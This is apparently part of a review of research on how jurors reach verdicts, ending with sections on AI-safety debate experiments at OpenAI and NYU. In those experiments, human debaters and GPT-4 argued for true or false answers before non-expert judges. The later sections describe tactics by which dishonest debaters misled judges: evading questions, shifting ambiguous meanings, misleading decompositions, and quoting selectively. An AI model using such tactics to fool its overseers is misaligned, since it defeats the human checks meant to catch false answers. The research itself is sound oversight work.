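Part of the disagreement about order may come from when experimenters ask for a judgement. In the second and third experiments of their 1992 paper, Pennington and Hastie varied how people evaluated the evidence. Those who made a single judgement at the end behaved as the story model predicts, and Bayesian and linear updating models described them less well. Those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved as if they were adjusting a running estimate. The completeness of the story affected decisions more in the conditions that encouraged people to build one.

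Keeping a running estimate of the probability of guilt can produce a recency effect even if jurors treat both sides alike. Suppose a juror starts at 50%, moves halfway to 100% after the prosecution's evidence and moves halfway to 0% after the defence's. If the prosecution goes first, the estimate rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the defence goes first, it falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. A Bayesian juror would end at 50% in either order if they started at even odds, multiplied the odds by three for the prosecution's evidence and divided them by three for the defence's.

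Qiao and Lagnado directly tested the effect of when people make judgements, using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted of murdering her two baby sons and later cleared on appeal. In the first study, 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. One group gave a judgement after every piece. Their average final estimate of guilt was 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did, and verdicts differed in the same direction. The other group gave a judgement only after each complete set of four, and the order made no significant difference.

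In a second study, 93 people judged the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The average final estimate was 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from judging the latest evidence piece by piece, not simply from hearing it last. A small order effect could have gone undetected with so few people.

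It might seem to follow that judging everything at the end is better. But the people who judged piece by piece were the ones whose estimates generally agreed with Bayes' rule, given their own earlier beliefs and their own ratings of the evidence. Those who judged the evidence in sets sometimes departed from it. When the defence came last in the first study, for example, their average estimate was 50%, although their own answers implied 63%. They avoided the order effect but did not combine the evidence as consistently. (Agreement with Bayes' rule shows only that someone's answers are consistent with each other, not that they are right.)

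These findings are not fully consistent. Engel and colleagues found recency even among people who were asked for a judgement only at the end. This may be because these people could see each item only once, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's participants saw four items as a set. Asking for a provisional opinion made no clear difference in the German experiments, but it did in Poland. There, people who had rated the first half of a case gave more extreme ratings after the second half, in the direction the second half favoured. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias.

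Jurors give one verdict at the end of a trial, though they may form opinions along the way. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates instead had to revise their probabilities after every round, which resembles Qiao and Lagnado's piece-by-piece condition. If the same effect occurs in debates, it could help whichever debater speaks last.

### Equal probabilities, different verdicts

Even if jurors worked out the probability of guilt correctly, they might not base the verdict on it. The psychologist Gary Wells demonstrated this in 1992 with a civil case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog, but she could not tell which company's bus it was. One group of mock jurors heard that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on the road and the Grey Bus Company for 20%. Another group heard that an attendant at a weighing station had recorded a blue bus at the relevant time, but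 another witness testified that such records were wrong 20% of the time.

Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%, but only 8.2% of the first group found the Blue Bus Company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second. This difference is called the Wells effect. It contradicts the theory that jurors find against a defendant whenever the probability passes some threshold, because no single threshold can explain both results.

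Wells suggested that people use evidence when they could learn something about it from the answer to the main question. The attendant's record was right if a blue bus killed the dog and wrong if a grey bus did, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the traffic whichever bus killed the dog. Wells tested this with a scenario in which an official had examined tyre tracks. Mock jurors tended not to find the company liable if the official said the tracks matched 80% of its buses and 20% of its rival's. They tended to find it liable if the official, using a technique that is right 80% of the time, believed a blue bus was responsible.

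In 1999, Keith Niedermeier, Norbert Kerr and Lawrence Messé proposed a later explanation that is closer to the story model. They suggested that jurors are reluctant to find the company liable when they can easily imagine a grey bus hitting the dog. In one of their versions of the case, the official with the matching technique admits under cross-examination that it could have been a grey bus. The jurors' estimate of the probability that a blue bus hit the dog stayed the same, but fewer found the Blue Bus Company liable. A rival story can therefore affect a verdict without making the juror think the first story less likely.

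Jurors may also think it unfair to hold a company liable on the basis of traffic figures alone. Hal Arkes and colleagues found in 2012 that people who agreed with this were much more likely to decide in the company's favour. If so, they are not mistaken about the facts, but following this principle makes their verdicts less accurate. Suppose blue buses cause 80 of 100 such accidents. Jurors who always found the Blue Bus Company liable would be wrong 20 times. If they found it liable at the rates in Wells's experiment, they would be wrong about 75 times with the traffic figures and about 40 times with the attendant's record, even though the two are equally informative.

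### How far the results apply to real trials

All these experiments simplify the trial. Pennington and Hastie's students heard 100 sentences. Qiao and Lagnado recruited participants online and paid them £1.50 for a nine-minute task, and their answers did not affect a real defendant. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite critics who think that students given greatly simplified materials may behave differently from people in a real court. Engel and colleagues accept that the richer context of a long trial might cancel out order effects, but they think lawyers' interpretation of the evidence could add to them.

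The student samples are the smaller problem, because similar effects have appeared in people from jury pools and in practising judges. The short materials are a more serious problem, because someone who hears 100 sentences in an awkward order has only a few minutes to rearrange them. A juror in a two-week trial has many evenings, and hears two closing arguments that do much of the rearranging. But a long trial also gives jurors more to forget and more gaps to fill.

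Recent experiments mostly vary which side's evidence comes first, not whether each side's evidence forms a story, so they extend this research but don't directly test the 1988 result. Their results on order are mixed. Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect when people judged evidence in sets. A 2022 study by Enide Maegherman and colleagues found that recency affected how likely people thought the suspect was to be guilty, but not how often they convicted.

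Most of these mock jurors also decided alone, and the story model covers only the verdict a juror reaches before deliberation. Deciding in groups could make the effect of presentation larger. If we drew juries of twelve at random from people like the students in the 1988 experiment, about 97% would start with a majority for conviction when only the prosecution used story order, and about 5% when only the defence did. If the initial majority then usually prevailed, a 47-point difference in individual verdicts would become a difference of about 92 points in jury verdicts. But deliberation could make the difference smaller if jurors with different stories pointed out the gaps in each other's accounts.

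## Evidence from real juries and trials

Real jurors deliberate together, unlike most mock jurors, but researchers have seldom been able to listen. In the mid-1950s, the legal scholar Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel recorded the deliberations of five civil juries in Wichita, Kansas, with the consent of the judge and the lawyers but without the jurors' knowledge. When this became public in 1955, the US Attorney General censured the researchers, a Senate committee held hearings, and Congress and most states banned the recording of juries, even for research.

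### What jurors say to each other

Half a century later, Conley and Conley still had little material for *Stories from the jury room* (2009). They used published excerpts from a Wisconsin criminal deliberation that the television series *Frontline* broadcast in 1986, partial transcripts from several civil cases, and a complete transcript of one civil deliberation. They studied how the jurors used everyday storytelling to make sense of conflicting evidence and persuade each other.

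Rossner (2019), in *Storytelling Rituals in Jury Deliberations*, distinguishes the stories jurors tell from the reasons they give. A story is an account of events in the order they happened, told to make a point, whereas a reason justifies an opinion by a general principle. In the Johnson case, a juror would be telling a story by saying that Johnson went home, brooded and came back armed, and giving a reason by saying that "people who carry knives expect trouble".

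Conley and Conley found that jurors follow the same storytelling conventions as lawyers, and that jurors together produce a "master narrative" on which they base the verdict. Conley and Conley consider this consistent with the story model, but that model describes one person who composes several stories, compares them and accepts the best. Rossner describes jurors continually revising a shared story as they propose, challenge, adopt and discard elements of it. For example, a jury could accept the defence's claim that Johnson usually carried the knife but reject Johnson's reason for returning to the bar.

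Testing a story piece by piece could help jurors find the truth, because it exposes weak steps that are easy to miss in a smooth narrative. But the account they settle on may be one that neither lawyer proposed, so neither had a chance to rebut it. It may also include material from outside the trial, since jurors draw on stories from their own lives.

Chicago-Kent College of Law's *jury behavior*, an annotated bibliography, reports that many of the jurors Conley and Conley studied had started to assemble a shared account well before deliberations, although the judge had told them to wait. Since the 1990s, Arizona has allowed jurors in civil trials to discuss the evidence during breaks, provided that all of them are present and they reserve judgement on the outcome. One argument for the rule is that jurors can correct each other's misunderstandings of early evidence, which can otherwise lead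 them to misread later evidence.

To evaluate the rule, the Arizona Supreme Court let Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues film 50 civil trials and everything the juries said in the jury room (*Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, 2003). According to the American Bar Foundation (2007), 95% of the jurors agreed to take part, but litigants and lawyers were less willing, so the cases may not be typical. At a lawyers' meeting, Shari Diamond listed three misconceptions about jurors: that they make up their minds before deliberating, that they vote immediately, and that the majority browbeats everyone else (*A Peek into the Jury Room*, ABA Journal). In a later analysis of 50 civil cases, Diamond and Mary Rose found that jurors seldom commented on how witnesses behaved off the stand, and generally gave such remarks less weight than the evidence.

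Jurors rely heavily on their ideas of normal behaviour, as the story model predicts. Rossner describes a drug-smuggling case in which the defendant, an unemployed mother of a young child, had flown from Arizona to New York twice in two weeks with a friend who was a smuggler. The defence said the trips were holidays. Most jurors thought a woman in her position would not take two holidays so close together, and would know what her friend did. Their inference may have been sound, but it depended on their beliefs about unemployed mothers, a subject no witness had testified about.

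A jury can also agree on the facts and still not choose the verdict that fits them best. Reed, the defendant in the *Frontline* case, had bought a gun although his criminal record made it illegal for him to have one. *But did he know it was a gun?*, an analysis of the broadcast, notes that the defence had Reed testify, which showed the jury his limited mental abilities and soft-spoken manner. The sociologists Douglas Maynard and John Manzo found that jurors who thought he met every element of the charge came to see their task as doing justice, and told stories from their own lives that supported an acquittal. Someone who saw only the verdict might think the jury had misunderstood the evidence.

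Researchers can't easily tell from recordings how often deliberation changes the result. A study by Nicole Waters and Valerie Hans found that 62% of jurors changed their minds at least once, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's summary. But Bornstein and Greene's *Jury Decision Making* reports that the side with the initial majority wins in about 90% of trials. Both figures can be true because jurors can change their minds while still hearing evidence, and can change them back. Bornstein and Greene add that jurors in the minority apparently give in only when careful discussion has convinced them.

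Rossner analysed a video of one mock jury in Sydney, which was trying a man for a bombing on a commuter train. She suggests that jurors can converge because telling a story together gives them a common rhythm and a feeling of solidarity, which makes them more committed to telling it together. If so, jurors could become more attached to their account without learning anything new about the case. One mock jury cannot show how common this is, or whether it makes verdicts less accurate.

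### How often judges and juries agree

In the same decade, Kalven and Zeisel also studied juries without recording them. For *The American Jury* (1966), they asked 555 trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had heard. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 trials for serious crimes in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C.

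| | Kalven and Zeisel (1950s) | Eisenberg and colleagues (2000–2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the earlier cases and 75% of the later ones. Both figures count half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals. In the later study, agreement is about 70% if we count hung juries as disagreements and 77% if we leave them out.

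Chance could account for much of an agreement rate of 70% to 80%, because both judges and juries usually convict. In the later study, judges would have convicted in about 82% of the cases with a verdict, and juries convicted in about 70%. Spencer points out that if each had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

Agreement also varied widely by location, from 89% in the Phoenix area and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. The lower rate in the Bronx may reflect which cases reached trial there rather than worse juries. If lawyers expect local juries to acquit, they will settle different cases by plea bargain, and the remaining cases may be harder to decide.

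When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34% of the disagreements to different views of the facts alone, 21% to values alone and 45% to a mixture of the two. They thought that close evidence frees jurors to follow their own values, an idea known as the liberation hypothesis. Farrell and Givelber re-examined it in *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010). But in the 1950s study, all the information about the juries' reasons came from the judges.

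### How far verdicts follow the evidence

In the later study, jurors as well as judges rated how close each trial had been on a seven-point scale, from evidence that strongly favoured the prosecution to evidence that strongly favoured the defence. Eisenberg and colleagues used these ratings as a measure of the strength of the prosecution's evidence, which they grouped as weak, medium or strong. The table gives conviction rates calculated from their counts, excluding hung juries.

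| Prosecution's evidence | Judge would convict (judge's rating) | Jury convicted (judge's rating) | Jury convicted (jurors' rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7 of 26 (27%) | 12 of 26 (46%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Medium | 116 of 149 (78%) | 91 of 149 (61%) | 91 of 149 (61%) |
| Strong | 112 of 113 (99%) | 98 of 113 (87%) | 95 of 97 (98%) |

The jurors' ratings predict their verdicts almost perfectly, but the jurors gave those ratings after the verdict. Coherence shifts of the kind found in mock jurors would produce this pattern even if the evidence had been evenly balanced. The middle column is a fairer test because the judges gave their ratings before they knew the jury's decision. In that column, the conviction rate rises from 46% to 87%, which is still a strong relationship, although the weak group had only 26 cases.

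Hans (2025) reports in *Juries Judging Science* that studies routinely find the strength of the evidence to be the most important influence on jury verdicts, whether judges or jurors assess that strength. This counts against the popular claim that jurors simply choose the better story.

It does not show how much presentation matters, however, because judges hear the same witnesses and closing arguments as the jury. If a prosecutor makes a thin case sound convincing, the judge may rate the evidence as strong and the jury may convict, and this would appear in the table as a verdict that followed the evidence. Judge and jury also often disagreed about how strong the evidence was, putting it in the same one of the three groups only 56% of the time, according to Spencer. The scale was also ambiguous, since a middle rating could mean that both sides had strong evidence or that neither did.

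Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries need stronger evidence to convict than judges do. In cases that judges rated at the midpoint of the scale, the judges would have convicted about 65% of the time and juries convicted about half the time. One point further towards the prosecution, the figures were over 90% and nearly 80%. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for location, type of charge and the make-up of the jury. Complicated evidence does not seem to explain it. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the cases the judge considered simple and 81% of those considered moderately complex. Agreement fell to 54% in the most complex cases, but there were only 13 of these.

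The defence's case also matters. Daniel Givelber and Amy Farrell studied the same trials and found, according to a summary by Chicago-Kent College of Law, that juries acquitted about 79% of the time when the defendant claimed innocence, had no criminal record and had at least one supporting witness with no stake in the case. Such a witness makes the defence's story easier to believe. But innocent defendants are probably also more likely to have one, so the acquittals could be due to better stories, better evidence or both.

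### From agreement to accuracy

Judge and jury can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Spencer shows what follows if we make two assumptions: that they are equally accurate, and that one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1))

Without hung juries, agreement was 77% in the later study and 80% in the earlier one. The formula turns these figures into accuracies of 87% and 89%, or about one wrong verdict in eight or nine. (The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are both right only 13% or 11% of the time. The agreement rate cannot rule this out, so Spencer has to assume that they are right more often than not.)

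Spencer expects these estimates to be too high. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, jury accuracy in the later study falls to 82%. Shared mistakes matter even more here, because a coherent but false case could mislead both judge and jury, and the more often that happens, the more the agreement rate overstates the jury's accuracy. Suppose both are misled in 10% of trials and their mistakes in the other 90% are independent. They would still agree 77% of the time if the jury were right in only 76% of trials overall.

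A verdict can be "right" because it matches what happened or because it correctly applies the standard of proof to the evidence presented. Acquitting a guilty person on weak evidence is right only in the second sense. The formula works for either sense, but it can't be used to work out how often a jury is right in both.

Spencer also fitted a statistical model that treats the defendant's true guilt as an unknown and estimates it from the verdicts and the ratings of the evidence. In one version, about 28 of every 100 defendants were not guilty, and juries convicted 7 of them. Juries acquitted 10 of the 72 who were guilty. On these figures, about one convicted defendant in ten was not guilty. Judges would have convicted more of the innocent and acquitted fewer of the guilty, though the first difference is uncertain.

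Spencer warns against applying these figures to other courts, because the four locations were not chosen to be representative. The model also does not account for cases where judge and jury agree because strong but misleading evidence persuaded them both, so it offers little help in estimating how often a convincing but false story wins.

### What difference a lawyer makes

Kalven and Zeisel considered unequal lawyers a minor cause of disagreement between judge and jury. But a lawyer who persuaded both judge and jury would not cause disagreement, so Kalven and Zeisel's method would miss much of what a good lawyer can do. Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers does not isolate the lawyer's effect either, because defendants with more money or better cases may find better lawyers.

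James Anderson and Paul Heaton avoided this problem in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), a study of murder cases in Philadelphia. About one in five defendants who could not afford a lawyer got a public defender, and the rest got a court-appointed private lawyer. The assignment was effectively random, so both groups should have had a similar mix of strong and weak cases. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

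If the two groups contained the same share of murderers, their different conviction rates mean that either appointed lawyers let too many innocent people be convicted, or public defenders helped too many guilty people escape a murder conviction, or both. The study cannot show which, because nobody knows who was guilty.

Anderson and Heaton's study also does not show that public defenders told better stories. Judges and lawyers they interviewed thought that appointed lawyers prepared less thoroughly, partly because the court paid them badly and they worked alone, while public defenders worked in teams. Better preparation can improve a closing argument, but it can also help a lawyer find a missing witness or negotiate a better plea bargain, in which case no jury hears a story.

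Testing whether skilled opponents help a listener requires questions with known answers. Chicago-Kent College of Law describes an experiment by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins in which college students answered mathematics problems after hearing rival "experts" recommend answers. Competition between the experts did not by itself improve the students' decisions, but students unfamiliar with the material did better when the experts faced penalties for lying or a chance that someone would check their claims. Mathematics problems are very different from a murder trial, but the result fits the economic models in which competition works because lying carries a penalty or claims can be checked.

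### Convictions later shown to be wrong

The truth occasionally comes out after a trial. The case of the Central Park jogger, a woman who was raped and nearly killed in New York in 1989, shows how people can believe a false account despite contrary evidence. Police questioned a group of teenagers who had been in the park that night, and four of them confessed on video. Juries convicted five teenagers in 1990, although the DNA found on the victim matched none of them. The prosecution argued that another attacker had got away. In 2002, Matias Reyes confessed to committing the crime alone, and the DNA was his.

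The juries convicted the teenagers on a story that had a group of attackers, a sequence of events and the defendants' own confessions. When the Manhattan district attorney's office later asked a court to overturn the convictions, it acknowledged that the confessions contradicted each other on almost every important detail. The story accounted for the DNA evidence by assuming an unknown attacker, but this extra assumption did not make the story more probable. Still, an unidentified accomplice was not an absurd idea, and the juries had no competing account that named the real attacker.

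Sally Clark was convicted in 1999 of murdering her two sons, partly on the basis of a faulty statistic. An expert witness told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring the chance of one such death, as if the two were independent, although a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely after a first. A pathologist had also failed to disclose test results that pointed to an infection in one of the boys, so the defence could not use them to challenge the prosecution's account. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2003.

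Exonerations are a biased sample of wrong verdicts. Bornstein and Greene note that DNA can settle guilt in only a small percentage of cases. Someone serving a long sentence for murder has more time and more reason to fight a conviction than someone who spent three months in jail for theft. Wrongful acquittals are even less likely to be discovered, since the state can seldom try the same person twice.

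Samuel Gross and colleagues reduced this problem in 2014 by studying death sentences, which courts and lawyers review especially thoroughly. They estimated that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. This is a minimum for one unusual group of cases, so it does not contradict Spencer's much rougher estimate of one in ten.

To find out whether coherent stories mislead juries more often than they help, researchers would need to compare the accounts in wrongful convictions with those in similar cases where the defendant was certainly guilty. Even a complete list of wrongful convictions would not be enough, because the prosecution persuaded the jury in every case on it. Suppose that 90% of wrongful convictions rested on a coherent story. If 90% of correct convictions did too, a juror could learn nothing from the story's coherence. If only 60% of correct convictions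 did, coherence would be a warning sign, and if all of them did, it would be slight evidence of guilt.

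## Debate experiments with human debaters

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and New York University staged debates on questions with known answers, so they could count how often a false answer won. They used human debaters in place of AI systems, which could not yet argue well enough to be worth testing.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

If a company pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has little reason to get them right. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, start from this problem. Their team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules of debate that would let a non-expert get correct answers out of experts. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating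 ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose this target because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, not just a statistical edge over some baseline. Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. *Writeup* mainly describes what went wrong, so it gives no error rate to compare with later experiments.

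Nobody in these debates could make the dishonest debater answer a question, whereas a trial judge can order a witness to answer. During one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. The debate judge then had two open questions to track and could easily lose sight of the first. With tactics like this, dishonest debaters often gained control of what Barnes and colleagues call the "narrative flow" and steered it away from the weak parts of their case.

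Dishonest debaters also did well by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. Each of their claims could then be true even though their answer was false, so a judge who checked the claims one at a time would find nothing wrong. Jurors 109 and 128 in the Johnson case likewise reached opposite verdicts from almost the same episodes.

Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater presented a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it than when the honest debater was the one building a case. This impression comes from watching debates, not from measurement, but it fits the story model's account of a defence that offers no story.

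### Recursion and cross-examination

The team responded with stricter rules. Both debaters write at the same time, and each supports their position with two to four short claims. They then object to parts of each other's arguments, and each decides which objections to concede and which to challenge. The next round is only about one challenged objection. This process, called recursion, continues until the debaters reach a fixed depth or have no objections left in dispute. The winner of the last, very narrow round wins the debate.

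An example adapted from Barnes and colleagues shows how this works. A dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, they claim that five of them are up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, and the next round is about that objection alone. The dishonest debater now says there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The judge no longer has to think about the numbers above 10.

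The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice; if it excludes 5, the range contains only one. The dishonest debater can wait to see which step the honest one attacks and then choose the meaning that defends that step. Recursion makes this easier because the judge sees a small piece of the argument without its context.

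The same trick worked in the physics debates. In one, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The water level actually hardly changes, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and air weighs almost nothing. The argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg": the ice alone, and the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, because more of it is now submerged, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. Honest debaters had trouble explaining this switch in 250 characters.

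The proposed remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which does not know what has happened since. Here the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the answer is no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the answer is yes, they attack the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, they show the judge the contradiction. Police rely on the same idea when they question suspects in separate rooms.

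Because people can't be copied as easily as AI systems, Barnes and colleagues used a substitute. Whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer, they went back to the earlier point in the debate, committed the debater to that answer and replayed the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. The team thought cross-examination looked promising in several examples, but they did not claim to have reached 90%, and they were still working on arguments too large for either debater to check.

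### Arguments that did not help readers

Researchers at New York University returned to written stories, where they could compare large numbers of judgments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

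The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could search the story for every question. For some questions they had nothing else, for others they also had the quotations that the rival writers had picked, and for the rest they had the quotations and the arguments. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the quotations and 68–72% with the quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer.

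The evidence that rival advocates selected therefore helped the judges, but the advocates' explanations of it did not. The benefit from the evidence is consistent with the economic models of trials. Those models do not cover the result for explanations because they leave out speeches.

Judges favored longer arguments, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Ten extra words raised the chance that a judge would choose the argument's answer by about 1.2 percentage points. In a survey of 91 of the judges, 21 said they had stopped using the arguments, or never used them, because they found them misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

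Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments did not help because neither writer had answered the other. They added a round of rebuttals in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time they chose the 16 most accurate of 32 trial judges and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. The remaining answers were mistakes or abstentions.

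The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges earned more on average by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The final error rate was 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with arguments and rebuttals. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. With 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and reasoned that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, and the inference turns it into a complete story with a motive, but there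 are no bounty hunters in the original. The opposing writer could say so but could not prove it by quoting the text, because a quotation can't show that something is absent from the rest of it.

Parrish and colleagues read a sample of the arguments themselves and noticed that the balance between the two sides depended largely on the type of question. If one answer was plainly false, its defender had to lie or take facts out of context, and was at a strong disadvantage. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both sides could make a reasonable case, and their arguments were about equally convincing.

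### Debate and consultancy without the story

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judges. Nineteen people, including twelve students from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. They judged human debaters in some sessions and GPT-4, then a leading language model, in others. In consultancy, the judge heard from a single adviser, who defended a wrong answer half the time.

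| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

A judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would score −1 under the scoring rule, so human debates were the only setting in which the average judge gained anything by listening. Judges probably could not have reached 100% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, based on the debaters' ratings of the questions.

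The ten-point gap in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and it is the only significant difference in accuracy in the study. The researchers did not randomly assign sessions to the two formats. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, with a somewhat different group of people. The difference remained significant after controlling for who was judging (*p* = 0.049), but a few different judgments could have made it non-significant.

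Their analysis of the mistakes shows more clearly why an opponent might help. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, so the problem was which passages they quoted. In debate, the opponent could supply the missing passage. In feedback sessions, participants advised judges to compensate for the lack of an opponent by presenting the opposing case to the consultant themselves. An honest consultant would then look for evidence against that case, and a dishonest one might slip up while trying to do the same.

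Michael and colleagues analyzed only about two dozen human debates that judges got wrong. The honest debater had often failed to use important evidence (46% of mistakes), or the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side (38%). In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could refute a lie. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% (two debates), but in 29% the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's. In the story model's terms, plausibility misled these judges more often than eloquence did. The percentages overlap because a mistake could have several causes.

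Judges were also too confident. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95% in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023), one of the researchers, calls the overall result both reassuring and worrying. Judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, even though the students had come in for several hours a week over several months. The judges had also learned the correct answer after every debate, which jurors never do.

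### Weaker and stronger advocates

When skilled humans argued in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that greater skill in arguing makes judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

A little arithmetic shows how skill can harm consultancy. Let *t* be how often the judge sides with a consultant who is defending the true answer, and *f* how often the judge sides with one who is defending the false answer. If both happen equally often, then

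accuracy = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*)

The difference *t* − *f* is the consultant's truth advantage. For GPT-4, *t* was 74% and *f* was 13%, an advantage of 61 points. Human consultants defending the false answer won 40% of the time. For overall accuracy to be 74%, those defending the true answer must have won about 88% of the time, which makes their advantage 48 points. The human consultants were more persuasive than GPT-4 on both sides, but their win rate was 27 points higher when they defended the false answer and only 14 points higher when they defended the true one. Greater persuasiveness can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether it helps the true case or the false one more.

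The evidence that skill has opposite effects in the two formats is weak. Neither the rise in debate nor the fall in consultancy is statistically significant on its own. The two changes differ by 12 points, but with these sample sizes the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

GPT-4 also differed from the students in ways other than skill. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people, and judges thought it was much worse at answering its opponent. Michael and colleagues suggest that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it an unusually poor liar. Khan and colleagues' later experiment tested the effect of persuasiveness more directly by varying it among language models.

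### Why the results differ

The Parrish studies and the 2023 experiment conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a reader who already has the story and both sides' quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two advocates than with one who may be lying. They did not test judges who saw only the quotations, so we can't tell how much of the judges' 84% accuracy came from the arguments and how much from the evidence the two sides picked.

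Michael and colleagues think that judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay the debaters little attention. They also stress that their debates had no fixed length. The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not much more than two, but debaters never knew which round would be the last, so they always had to expect a reply. In the Parrish studies, a writer could make a misleading claim knowing they would never have to defend it.

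The judge's questions probably helped too. In early trials without them, honest debaters often agreed to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. The debaters also gave their opening statements simultaneously, so neither could frame the dispute first, and the dishonest one had to invent a convincing narrative without seeing the honest case. Simultaneous openings address part of the problem with misleading frameworks that Barnes and colleagues had found.

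The debaters' skill is a less convincing explanation. The writers in the two-turn study were professionals with a financial incentive, and the researchers rated their arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. The choice of questions may matter more. Michael and colleagues used questions whose answers careful readers had all agreed on, and this should exclude many of the matters of interpretation that left the two sides evenly matched. Judges can also use a quotation to settle a question about what happens in a story, but the physics judges could not have learned what "displacement" meant from one.

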